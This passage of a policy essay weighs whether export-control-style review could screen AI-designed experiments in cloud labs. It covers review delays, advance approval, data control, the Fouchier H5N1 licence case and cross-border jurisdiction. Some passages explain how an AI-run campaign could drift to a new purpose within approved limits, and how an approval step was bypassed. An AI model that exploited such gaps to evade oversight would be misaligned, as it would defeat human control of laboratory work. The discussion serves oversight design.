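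The six rounds took six months, or about 30 days each. The last three took two months, or about 20 days each. The mixtures usually needed only 20 hours in the incubator, so most of each round went on other things, some of which people did. Staff prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote every robot protocol. They also changed some of the stock solutions when early results varied too much, and improved the cell extract and the DNA template halfway through. GPT-5 analysed the data and designed the plates.

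Software checked each design before the robots ran it. The check confirmed that the robots could carry out the design with the available reagents and permitted volumes, but it did not assess whether the results could be misused. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail. Of the 480 plates that ran, two had fundamental design errors.

### How many cases would be waiting

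The number of cases in a queue follows from how quickly they arrive and how long each one stays:

cases waiting = arrivals per day × days of review

By Little's law, the average number of pending cases equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average days each takes. The law holds for long-run averages, provided that cases leave about as fast as they arrive. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed about 104 applications a day and took an average of 38 days on each, so about 3,950 would have been pending at any time. With the 2025 figures of 84 a day and 62 days, the estimate is about 5,180, nearly a third more, although BIS processed a fifth fewer applications. The true number in 2025 was probably higher, because exporters' accounts suggest that applications were arriving faster than BIS could finish them.

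The same calculation for the GPT-5 project uses the larger totals, spread evenly over 182 days. The results differ greatly depending on what reviewers treat as a case.

| Unit of review | Cases in the project | New cases a day | Waiting at 38 days | Projects that would equal BIS's fiscal 2023 caseload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 36,000 | 198 | about 7,500 | about 1 |
| Plate | 580 | 3.2 | about 120 | about 65 |
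| Round | 6 | 0.03 | about 1 | about 6,300 |

If reviewers treated each mixture as a case, this one project would produce nearly twice as many new cases a day as the whole American licensing system receives. If they treated each round as a case instead, an agency with BIS's caseload could cover thousands of such projects a year.

The amount of work also depends on the unit being reviewed. At ten minutes per case, reviewing all the mixtures would take 6,000 hours, or roughly three years' work for one person, while reviewing the plates would take about 97 hours. A round would need much more than ten minutes, but even at two full working days each, all the rounds would take less than a hundred hours.

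Comparing 36,000 experiments directly with BIS's 38,000 applications would be misleading, because BIS reviews an order for twenty incubators as one application. The nearest equivalent to an application in the GPT-5 project is probably a plate or a round. Neighbouring mixtures may differ only in how much salt they contain, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing by studying them individually. The model's laboratory notebook entries are more informative, because in them it interprets the previous data and explains what it will test next. A reviewer who looked at whole rounds would have fewer cases and could see more easily how the work was developing.

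The number of cases is therefore a less serious obstacle than the figure of 36,000 makes it seem. People can't review every mixture in detail, but they don't need to review each mixture separately.

### Delay when each round depends on the last

The queue formula assumes that new cases keep arriving while the old ones wait. That is roughly true of exports. A manufacturer with six unrelated orders can apply for six licences on the same day and, at the 2023 average, have all the answers about 38 days later. In the GPT-5 project, the model could not design the second round until it had data from the first. Six rounds would mean six consecutive waits:

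total time = rounds × (days per round + days of review)

If each review took 38 days, the six-month project would take 410 days. At the 2025 average of 62 days per review, it would take 554 days, or about a year and a half.

The same review delay lengthens a campaign by a larger proportion when the laboratory is faster. If the detergent maker's enzyme tests took two days a round, twenty rounds would take 40 days without review. With a 38-day review before each round, they would take 800. Even if each review took only the nine days that BIS has for its first look, the campaign would take 220 days. A one-day review would bring it to 60 days, which the company might accept.

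A laboratory could wait for review less often by running more experiments in each round, but it would then have to choose more of them without knowing the results of the others. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* gives a small indication of how much those results help. When an AI agent chose which samples on a 28-sample plate to measure, looking at each result before choosing the next, it typically reached the best one at about the seventh measurement. A random order would take 14.5 on average. This was one plate and one model, and a chemist's fixed list might also have beaten a random order. But the agent got a result after roughly every fifteen minutes of instrument time, so a review of even one day between measurements would have made that way of working pointless.

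The laboratory could also keep the loop running by setting doubtful cases aside for people to review while the robots ran the rest. If an automatic screen cleared 99% of the mixtures in the GPT-5 project, people would still have to review 360, or about 60 a round. Nearly all of these would probably be harmless, as in the base-rate example, and the screen would be no more likely to flag the steps of a split programme than other mixtures.

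### Licence exceptions and approval in advance

A defender of the export-control model could object that these calculations use its slowest route. Most exports never go through an individual review. In fiscal 2023, American companies exported $8.5 billion of goods under BIS licences and $18.2 billion under licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain listed items without applying if the sale meets published conditions. Together these made up about 1.3% of American exports, so nearly all exports left the country without either. General authorisations play a similar role in the EU, where they made up most of the 2024 total.

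The American Validated End-User programme approves foreign companies as trusted customers. Officials review a company's technology plans, compliance arrangements and customers, and once it is approved, exporters can ship it specified items without a new licence each time. BIS counted 411 such shipments to companies in China and India in fiscal 2023. On this model, the detergent maker would apply once for permission to test its enzyme with named salts and stabilisers, and its AI system could then run any number of rounds within those limits.

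The laboratory in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* worked in this way, although the aim was to control how the agent used the instrument. A researcher approved the objective, the measurement method, the number of injections (single measurements by the instrument) and the samples the agent could use. Software checked each request against these limits. At one point the agent worked for nearly eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests during the campaign, mostly for practical reasons such as a busy instrument. Approval in advance can therefore remove nearly all the waiting for routine work.

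However, advance approval usually takes longer to get. The Department for Business and Trade's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2024) reports that in 2022 the British government reached a first decision within 60 working days on 89% of applications for standard individual licences, but on only 26% of those for open individual licences, which cover repeated shipments. An official who approves many future shipments at once has more to consider. An experimenter who makes one long application at the beginning could still save time overall, as long as the approved limits continue to fit the work.

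Approvals given in advance may not fit a research project for long. The American programme specifies the approved goods and sites in advance, so an exporter can tell before shipping whether the approval covers a sale. In research, the results of one round often give good reason to change the next. During the GPT-5 project, the model repeatedly suggested reagents that were not on its list, so many that staff asked it to rank them. Staff then bought those that were commercially available and added them for later rounds, and several ended up in the best mixtures. In the other laboratory, about twenty minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign record without going through the approval step.

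People made both changes, and both were harmless. Still, these cases show how soon a research plan can exceed its approved limits, and how easily a busy team may bypass an approval process that has no provision for changes.

Reviews need not add much time. If the GPT-5 project had needed one 38-day review at the start and another for the extra reagents, it would have taken 258 days instead of 410. The model could also have continued with the old reagents during the second review. Approval in advance deals fairly well with delay if the limits are wide enough to make such requests rare, but the reviewer then sees less of the work.

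What the reviewer misses matters more for misuse. Suppose the detergent maker has approval for forty ingredients. If its AI system requests a forty-first, software can stop the request immediately. But the campaign might shift to a different question using the same forty ingredients, without crossing any limit. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* states that its checks control which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. Software can easily enforce limits on materials and quantities because it can read them from the protocol, but enforcing a limit on the campaign's purpose would require somebody to judge what the accumulated results were for.

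Export officials have a related problem with trusted customers, whose plans can change after approval. Officials can inspect these customers and can withdraw approval, as BIS did in 2025 when it revoked Validated End-User authorisations in China. A laboratory could similarly approve a campaign at the start, have people review it after every few rounds, and suspend it if the work had drifted from the approved plan. It would not need human review before every experiment.

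### How much of the delay is avoidable

The same defender could add that recent American waiting times reflect a badly run agency, and that a screening system could copy the law without the backlog. CSIS also considers the delays mainly administrative and fixable under existing law. Firms in its survey reported that most allied countries finish reviews within 60 days. The UK government reached a first decision within 20 working days on 62% of standard individual applications in 2022. It says that it missed its published targets for 2025 as a whole while it moved to a new licensing platform, but that results improved later in the year.

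There is evidence of administrative trouble at BIS. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016 despite a growing workload. The law firm Miller & Chevalier links the slower licensing of 2025 and early 2026 to staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other factors. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren cites a loss of roughly 20% of staff, though this figure is for the whole Commerce Department. She also cites press reports that the head of BIS was holding up applications to review the documents himself.

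However, the turnover and shutdown of 2025 can't explain why the official average had already reached 60 days in 2024. They may have had more effect on applications that were still pending, which the average leaves out. Underfunding is also an uncertain explanation. Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024) reports that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said the budget for the agency's core export-control work had been flat since 2010 after inflation. If so, BIS was already short of money when its average was 38 days.

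Some of the delay is deliberate policy, so "administrative" seems the wrong word for it. Several firms told CSIS that applications for China appeared to be on hold at the final stage until BIS's leaders decided what the policy should be. BIS presents its strictness as an achievement, reporting that it granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, against more than 2,100 under the previous administration. A government can slow or stop licences for a foreign-policy reason unrelated to the particular item. Experiment reviewers could have similar policy disputes, but the method of review does not require them.

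The recent backlog matters a great deal to exporters, but even if BIS eliminated all the delay added since 2023, the average review would still take 38 days, which is too slow for a fast laboratory loop. That average is close to the 39 days that the timetable allows for a first review and one round of consultation, although many applications must have taken less time and others more. Some of the 38 days was surely avoidable, since an application may spend weeks in a queue for a few hours of attention. But even a British-style target of 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, would add 168 days to the six rounds of the GPT-5 project and nearly double its length.

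The hardest delay to remove is the wait for somebody outside the agency, such as an official visiting a foreign site or a government answering a question. Export officials usually avoid this wait by visiting after the goods have shipped. Of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2025, only 54 took place before a licensing decision, and the other 1,786 followed the shipment. The state can also act quickly when it already has the information, as the rule on oral notices shows.

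An experiment screen could be fast in the same circumstances. Software can compare a proposal with approved limits in seconds, much as DNA synthesis companies check orders against known dangerous sequences. A laboratory's own specialist might read a round's plan overnight. Neither could get an intelligence agency's assessment of the customer or another laboratory's records in that time, unless the information had been collected before the proposal arrived. A laboratory that runs a new round every two days would therefore have to limit outside enquiries to the customer and the campaign, and use only the quicker checks for individual rounds.

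## Control of physical goods and control of experimental results

Physical goods have several properties that help officials control them. Incubators awaiting an export licence stay in the warehouse, so licensing officials can wait for an answer from a foreign government. A control list can describe a fermenter by features that anyone can check, such as its capacity. A buyer licensed to receive twenty incubators cannot turn them into forty. Customs officers can open the crates. After delivery, inspectors can compare serial numbers with the paperwork, and the manufacturer can refuse to service machines that have left the university that bought them. If officials learn of a diversion while the goods are still at sea, they can sometimes get them back.

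Officials lose most of these advantages when the thing they want to control is information, which is the main product of most experiments.

### What a reviewer can do about a result

The detergent maker can tell a reviewer which ninety-six mixtures it will heat and what the instruments will measure, but not which mixture will do best, because the experiment is meant to find that out. The reviewer therefore has to approve the experiment without knowing its result. If one project in 500 is going to produce a finding that the reviewer would have wanted to stop, the reviewer cannot tell which one it is before the robots start. As with a split programme, the reviewer can only approve all the projects or none, but here even the customers do not know which project is dangerous.

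A cloud lab could partly solve the problem of controlling results by approving the run and then checking the data before releasing them. At that point the lab can examine the result and still holds every copy, which is about as close as it can get to inspecting physical goods before export. But customers usually see their data in near real time, and the AI system needs each round's data to design the next. If the AI system runs on the lab's own computers, the experiments can continue while the customer waits for the check. If the customer runs the AI system, the lab will have released the data from every round but the last before a final check begins.

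Once the customer has the results file, they can copy it freely. A state can stop future shipments of incubators by revoking a licence, but it cannot take back results that a chemist has already read. Tracing works somewhat better because the laboratory keeps records, though these end with the first recipient. Brockmann and colleagues also point out that in many states a prosecutor must show that the exporter acted intentionally, which may be hard if no human was involved after the initial coding.

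Losing control of an experimental result is in one way less worrying than losing control of a machine, because a table of measurements helps only people with the skill and materials to use it, while anyone can plug in an incubator and run it.

### Failed experiments and rankings

A result can be hazardous without being a recipe, because it can shorten somebody's search. Suppose a project has forty candidates, exactly one of which has the property it wants, and it tests them individually in random order. The average number of tests before it finds the right one is

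(number of candidates + 1) ÷ 2

which is 20.5 for forty candidates. If the project obtains data showing that thirty of the others failed, ten remain and the average drops to 5.5. Each of the thirty results, read alone, is only a report that something does not work. A ranking can save even more. If the right candidate is equally likely to be first, second or third on the list, the project needs two tests on average.

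The pesticide company from the earlier example would have good reason to rank its forty compounds by toxicity to people, so that it could drop the dangerous ones. That ranking would also be the most useful file in the project for anybody who wanted a toxic compound. A reviewer could not sensibly forbid the ranking, because without it the company might test a dangerous compound in a field.

Brockmann and colleagues list the scarcity of data on failed experiments among the factors that limit the misuse of AI tools in biochemistry. An automated laboratory records its failures as carefully as its successes, so it seems to produce information that a weapons programme would otherwise have to work out for itself. A reviewer who looked only for dangerous successes would miss the risk from the records of failed experiments.

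### How export law covers knowledge

Export law has dealt with information for more than twenty years. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, dates the Australia Group's decision to control intangible transfers to 2002. Since 2009, EU law has defined "export" to include sending controlled technology out of the Union by email, fax or telephone. (American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export.)

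The Australia Group's lists define technology as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Technical data are the recorded form of this information, such as plans, formulae, tables, specifications and instructions. Technical assistance is help from people, including training, consulting and passing on working knowledge, and it can be purely oral. The EU defines technical assistance more broadly, to include any technical support for development, manufacture or testing.

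Charatsis explains in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that an exporter with approval to send a customer a controlled machine may also send the minimum information needed to install, run and repair it. Other controlled technology needs its own licence, even if the recipient will apply it to something uncontrolled. A scientist with no interest in weapons may therefore need a licence to send a method abroad.

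Failed experiments fit awkwardly into the definition because of the word "necessary". Data on thirty failures help a project find the candidate that works, but nobody needs the data to make that candidate. An official could argue that the data are necessary for development, which comes before production. Still, the definition seems to have been written with blueprints in mind, and a list of failed candidates has little in common with them.

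Two exemptions remove a great deal of science from these controls. One covers information in the public domain, meaning technology or software available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The other covers basic scientific research, which the EU defines as work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

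Unlike the EU's, the American exemption for "fundamental research" includes applied research, provided that scientists in the field ordinarily publish and share the results. A university that improved a vaccine against a listed animal virus and published everything could be exempt in the United States, but perhaps not in the EU, because a better vaccine is a practical aim. A company that did the same work and kept the data secret would probably be exempt in neither.

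Charatsis doubts that the concept of basic research helps export officials much. He traces the definition to the *Frascati Manual*, a handbook that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wrote for measuring what countries spend on research. Misclassifying some projects is less serious in spending statistics than in export control, where an exporter can be prosecuted. The manual also recognises "oriented" basic research, which scientists expect to help solve practical problems, and notes that governments occasionally classify basic research for security reasons. Charatsis cites interviews with 49 scientists and policy makers, one of whom wondered how a visitor to a laboratory could tell whether the research there was basic or applied.

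The exemption may be narrower than it looks for AI-designed experiments. An AI system that optimises something needs an explicit target, such as the lower cost per gram in the GPT-5 project, and such a target, taken literally, is a specific practical aim.

### A cloud lab order under these rules

Brockmann and colleagues examine each step of using a cloud lab to see where export controls could apply when the customer and the laboratory are in different countries.

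While the customer is signing up and preparing the work, export controls apply most clearly to physical samples. A customer who posts a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical precursor to the laboratory may need a licence, as for any other shipment. An unlisted sample may need one under a catch-all clause. The protocol is harder to classify. Its technical instructions could in principle count as technical data, but Brockmann and colleagues think the code for a set of laboratory tasks is unlikely to amount to information required for developing a weapon.

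The customer also uses the provider's software at this stage. The Australia Group's lists include some software for toxic gas monitors and for machines that synthesise DNA, but they do not name software for operating cloud labs. Some states might also control AI tools that design molecules. Even a listed program usually stays on the provider's servers, and the customer uses it through a web page. States differ on whether giving such access is an export. An automated service does not readily fit the definition of technical assistance, but if the provider's staff help design the experiment, they may be giving assistance that needs a licence.

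While the experiment runs, the laboratory sends interim data to the customer, and the customer may send back new instructions. Either could be a transfer of controlled technical data. In a campaign of twenty rounds, somebody would have to classify about forty transfers.

When the work is finished, the laboratory returns the final data, any analysis by its software and sometimes a physical product. A listed product may need a licence, and so may the data and analysis. But Brockmann and colleagues expect the usual output, such as an improved DNA sequence or molecular structure, to be at technology readiness level 1 to 3. The scale runs from 1 (a basic principle observed) to 9 (a system proven in use), and level 3 is roughly an experimental proof of concept. Such early-stage output could fall under the basic research exemption, though this depends heavily on the case.

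When a cloud lab's customer sends no samples and wants no product back, only data crosses the border. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that export controls offer limited oversight of cloud labs, mainly because many of the transfers and services involved fall outside the controls or in a grey area.

Officials would probably treat early results according to their readiness level, but that approach does not match the wording of the exemption very well. The wording concerns the aim of the work, and a campaign to optimise a molecule can have a thoroughly practical aim while being years away from a product. In the best-known court case on the exemption, the judges read it strictly.

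### The licence for the H5N1 manuscript

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets have airways similar to those of humans, so the virus could presumably spread between people too. He submitted the work to the American journal *Science*. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the research, and in December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended leaving out some of the methods. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the work in full. In March the board supported publishing a revised version, though a third of its members were still opposed.

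The Dutch government had no law designed for this situation. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, recalls that it saw an export licence as the only instrument available. In March 2012 ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that anyone sending the virus or detailed information about it out of the EU needed a licence. No European government had previously required scientists to get a licence before sending a manuscript to an international journal.

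Fouchier considered his H5N1 study both basic research and practically useful, for instance for vaccine development. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes a Dutch official as saying that a detailed analysis of the law had ruled out the basic research exemption. Fouchier replied that he would never apply for a permit to publish. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he risked up to six years in prison. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012), the state secretary responsible, told parliament that he had taken into account the American board's favourable advice and the US government's acceptance of it.

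The medical centre then went to court over whether it had needed a licence. Fouchier's side argued that the study sought the genetic principles behind airborne transmission, and that it was in the public domain because its methods had already been published. The government replied that the individual experiments had practical objectives and that the known methods had produced new results. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the government, holding that showing how to make the virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal, and that exemptions must be read strictly because the law's purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court also found that scientists do not have the right to decide whether their own work is basic research.

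In 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment without ruling on the exemption. It held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had received his licence with no conditions attached and could not have improved his position by winning. Arms Control Law reports that the Dutch government believed the proceedings had vindicated it. Van der Bruggen thought the legal basis was still unclear. His reading seems closer to what the appeal court did, since the only judgment that interpreted the exemption no longer stood. In answers to the Tweede Kamer in 2015–16, the government still expected researchers to check before publication whether they needed a licence.

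The courts also left open how end-use analysis could apply to a published article. According to Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the licence was for sending the manuscript to the United States for publication in *Science*. Officials could assess the journal as a recipient, but the journal's readers, in every country, would be the ones using the information. Charatsis finds it unclear even who the exporter is, since both the author and the editors may pass on controlled information. He also cites a European virologists' society's estimate that Dutch scientists alone published about a hundred manuscripts a year with information on listed pathogens.

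Enemark's main criticism is that, assuming the law applied, the government could only refuse the permit or allow full publication. In March 2012, ministers had mentioned publication for a limited group, but an export permit for a journal article could not achieve that. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", under which the government would let scientists send uncertain findings to selected recipients. Participants at the World Health Organization meeting had discussed a similar idea and thought it would take much more time and consultation.

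The case is a favourable test for control in one respect, because officials could read the result before deciding. A reviewer of a proposed experiment would have less information. But the control came too late. The National Institutes of Health referred the manuscript to the American advisory board in October 2011, so a version was in the United States about six months before the Dutch government licensed its export. American officials had meanwhile handled a similar study by Yoshihiro Kawaoka without export controls, and *Nature* published it before Fouchier's article appeared in June 2012.

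### The control on intrusion software

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, had a comparable dispute over computer security. In December 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or make the computer follow outside instructions. They mainly worried that companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems and software for generating, operating and delivering intrusion programs, and the technology for developing them, but not the programs themselves.

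Security researchers objected especially to the control on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product often has to show the manufacturer how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation can closely resemble technology for developing intrusion software. If the manufacturer was abroad, the researcher might need a licence to warn it confidentially. Information in the public domain was exempt, so the researcher might not need a licence to publish the same details to everyone, including attackers.

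The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. The United States dropped the proposal and renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed that the technology controls would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and they narrowed the wording on software. American rules based on the amended text took effect in 2022.

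The amendment allows researchers to send details of a flaw abroad to the people responsible for fixing it. Similar technical information is still controlled when someone sends it privately for another purpose, and officials still have to find out what that purpose is. The members kept the category of information but exempted certain recipients and uses, much as Enemark suggests for influenza research. This is easier in computer security, where the maker of a faulty program is an obvious person to tell, than in an enzyme campaign, where a surprising result may have no obvious recipient.

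### Why lists lag behind research

The flu and software cases both began with a category on a control list, but new research often has no category yet. Brockmann reports that the Australia Group meets at most twice a year and decides by consensus, and that critics also attribute its slowness to a lack of high-level political support. The GPT-5 project ran six rounds of experiments in six months, which may be the time between two meetings. Even so, the Group has agreed changes to its lists more consistently than the other three regimes.

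More meetings would not remove all of the delay. Members have to describe a listed item by its technical characteristics, which are still changing in a new field. They also have to consider whether the item is available from other countries, and they may disagree about how dangerous it is. They may also want to protect scientific cooperation and commercial opportunities. Some of this caution is sensible, because a premature entry could burden a whole field on the basis of a guess.

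Even with an existing control-list entry, it can be unclear whether something new is covered. Millett and Rutten (2020), in *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls*, describe an example from early in the pandemic. Many lists included "severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus", which governments had added because of the 2003 SARS outbreak. In March 2020 the international committee that names viruses placed the new virus in that species, so the lists appeared to cover it. The United States published guidance saying that they did not. British officials told Millett and Rutten the same when asked, but had not announced it. The Australia Group had met in February and said nothing about the virus. If the lists did apply, a researcher outside the United States might have needed a licence to export genetic material for a diagnostic test.

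Millett and Rutten suggest that governments could list diseases or genetic sequences instead of the names of organisms. In the long term, they would prefer to control material by its biological function, because function determines whether it could do harm. This seems a clear improvement for known materials, but it would help less in reviewing experiments, which are often run to find out what something does.

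Brockmann writes that many states prefer to rely on catch-all clauses and direct outreach to companies and scientists in a new field while control lists catch up. Catch-all clauses suit new technology because they do not need to describe the item, but they do need somebody who knows or suspects how it will be used. Outreach is partly a way to create that awareness. Officials hold conferences, publish guidance and answer enquiries, and companies tell them about suspicious approaches. Brockmann and colleagues cite a 2014 Canadian evaluation that found awareness-raising a more cost-effective way of getting organisations to comply with biosecurity rules. They add that a cloud lab that has been through outreach can no longer claim it did not know its obligations.

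Outreach helps less when the science is new. A provider can learn to recognise listed agents and implausible customers, but Brockmann and colleagues find few warning signs for work on novel agents, which the control lists also cover least well.

### Stopping the experiment before there is a result

A defender of export control could reply that the Dutch government intervened at the wrong point. Fouchier could not have written his manuscript without virus samples, animals, a high-containment laboratory and funding. An AI system's proposal likewise produces no data until somebody supplies the reagents, the equipment and a place to work. If officials control those, they can act before there is a result to copy.

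This is a good reply, and governments have acted on a version of it. In October 2014 the White House announced a pause on new grants for research that adds dangerous properties to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. The pause restricted funding, but like a control on materials, it applied before the results existed. DNA suppliers that screen their orders also intervene before there are results. A cloud lab is even better placed to intervene, because it owns the robots and can decline to start them.

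The physical work of research also remains an obstacle. Brockmann and colleagues note that cloud labs still cannot perform some techniques because they lack suitable robots, and that remote customers cannot watch an experiment in person and catch mistakes early. Customers still need laboratory experience to set good objectives and anticipate where an experiment may fail. Some work will therefore still need people in a conventional laboratory, where a state can inspect the premises and license the materials.

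A state can control physical materials in laboratories only if it knows where the laboratories are. In a September 2012 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government admitted that it had no complete list of sites holding potentially high-risk pathogens, and no law requiring laboratories to report such work regularly to a single authority. It had almost no legal biosecurity requirements beyond its safety rules, and no detailed policy for dual-use research at any stage from funding application to publication. The materials were there to be controlled, but the government had not yet built a system to control them. Countries can fix such gaps, and the letter set out plans to do so.

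Physical control also works much better for some materials than for others. A laboratory that needs a listed pathogen has to obtain it, and few other laboratories need it. A supplier has no reason to refuse orders for a split programme that uses salts, buffers and a common measuring instrument. A cloud lab could still stop any experiment it runs, but it would first have to identify the right one.

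The AI system may also have produced something hazardous before anyone orders a reagent. If it ranks forty compounds by promise, the customer has that ranking even if the laboratory refuses to make them. Refusal only leaves the ranking untested, which protects a great deal if the system's predictions are poor but much less if they are good, because the experiment would mostly have confirmed them. To control the ranking itself, a reviewer has to examine the system's output before the customer receives it, which means working with whoever runs the AI system as well as with the laboratory.

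## Export across a border and an experiment run in one place

A government can order a cloud lab not to run an experiment only if it has legal authority over the lab. Export law gives officials authority when something crosses the border or reaches a foreign person, but an experiment can be dangerous even if neither happens.

Between 2017 and 2021, Indiana University sent genetically modified fruit flies to thirty institutions in sixteen jurisdictions. The flies carried a gene for part of the toxin ricin. That part can't produce the toxin, but American export controls cover parts of ricin as well as the whole toxin. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes articles by law firms, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a settlement with the university in 2024 over the illegal exports. The university needed no export licence to breed the flies in Indiana, and if they had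 escaped there, export officials would have had no authority to act.

A screen for experiments has to apply to the work itself, wherever the materials and results go. Some domestic laws already cover research even if nothing leaves the building. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that China's Biosecurity Law requires biotechnology research to have a risk classification and forbids individuals to possess controlled biological equipment, with penalties of up to 10 million yuan.

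### One experiment in one, two or three countries

Suppose the detergent maker, its AI provider and the cloud lab are all American. The detergent maker posts its enzyme from Ohio to Boston and gets the data back. Nothing has left the country, so nobody applies for an export licence. That would be true even if the sample were a listed toxin, although other American laws restrict who may hold certain toxins.

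The main exception is the deemed export. If the cloud lab releases controlled technology to a foreign chemist on its staff, it has to apply for any licence an export to her country would need. Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026) explains that a release can be visual, oral or written, so a video call may be enough. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

Deemed-export rules apply inside the country, but they still depend on who receives the technology. An American colleague could read the same manual and run the same experiment without a licence, even though the experiment could be equally dangerous whoever ran it. The rules also cover only technology and source code, and they exempt published information and fundamental research.

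Now suppose that the detergent maker is German and orders the same tests from the lab in Boston. There are two main exports. When the company posts the enzyme, EU law applies, and the company would have to ask the German authorities for any licence. When the lab sends back data or leftover material, American law applies and the lab would have to ask BIS. An ordinary enzyme needs no licence in either direction unless a catch-all clause applies. (The data exchanged during the run mostly fall into the grey area that Brockmann and colleagues describe.)

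It is less clear whether the German company's remote use of the laboratory is also an export. The United States has long held that remote use of computing is not. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* cites a BIS opinion that a provider does not export software when customers use it online without downloading it. The firm cautions that such opinions depend on their facts and address providers rather than users.

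By the same reasoning, a customer in Germany who remotely operates an instrument in Boston has probably not received an export of the instrument. BIS controls the export of some laboratory instruments. *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (Shenai, Hurewitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a January 2025 rule on certain mass spectrometers for analysing proteins, instruments that BIS thought could threaten national security when combined with AI and biological design tools. A foreign laboratory may need a licence to buy one, but the rule does not obviously apply to a foreign customer who pays an American laboratory to use one.

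American policy on remote access is changing. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill still needed approval from the Senate and the President. In June, without waiting for the bill to become law, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

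Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel for BIS to treat access to a model as an export. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because, it said, it could not block only foreign users at short notice. Two weeks after the first letter, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. By then, a customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

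The concern in this case was cybersecurity, but a cloud lab could have the same practical problem. If the law depends on users' nationality, a provider that doesn't know it may have to stop serving everyone.

China has proposed to treat access differently. According to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), an October 2026 proposal would restrict exports of the weights of large AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, but those controls would not cover ordinary online access from abroad. The proposal would also generally let contract laboratories use certain drug-development platforms for foreign customers, as long as ownership of the platforms stayed in China. It would ban exports of technology for certain kinds of pathogen modification. The same remote session could therefore count as an export if the provider were American but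 not if it were Chinese.

In the third arrangement, the German company uses an American AI provider and a cloud lab in Singapore. The table shows who would have to apply if a transfer needed a licence.

| Transfer | Law that could apply | Who would apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider sends a design to the company | American | AI provider |
| Company sends the design to Singapore | EU, and possibly American | German company |
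| Company posts the enzyme | EU | German company |
| Laboratory returns the results | Singaporean | Cloud lab |

American law may apply in the second row because its re-export rules cover shipments from one foreign country to another. If the design contained controlled American technology, the German company might need an American licence to forward it, even though neither the sender nor the recipient was American. The same rules would apply if the Singapore lab later sold an American instrument to a buyer in another country. They also cover some foreign goods made with American parts or technology.

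U.S. re-export rules depend on a connection between the item and the United States. Measurements made in a Singapore lab do not seem to count as American technology merely because an American company built the instrument. If the lab used no controlled American technology to produce the results, Singapore's law would ordinarily govern their export to Germany.

The American rule on "support" for biological weapons instead covers the conduct of American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are, and of companies organised under American law. It would cover an American engineer at the Singapore lab even if she handled no American goods. This is the part of export law most like a rule about experiments, since it can apply when nothing is transferred. But it covers only knowing support, and it doesn't cover her Singaporean colleague if he does the same work without any American items.

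None of these rules requires anyone to get permission for the experiment itself. The German authorities might know about the sample and the American authorities about the design, but the robots that run the experiment are in Singapore. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) cites earlier analyses that raised the problem of experiments designed in one jurisdiction and carried out in another. It reports that screening when a digital design becomes physical work is still largely voluntary.

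The robots that run an experiment have a physical location, so if Singapore required a review before anyone ran certain experiments there, the requirement would apply whether the customer was Singaporean or German and whoever supplied the AI system. The United States could do the same for experiments in Boston. The absence of an export is therefore a serious objection to using export law for domestic experiments, but not to government screening in general. An ordinary domestic law could cover these experiments, although only in laboratories in the country that passes it.

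### When a refused customer goes abroad

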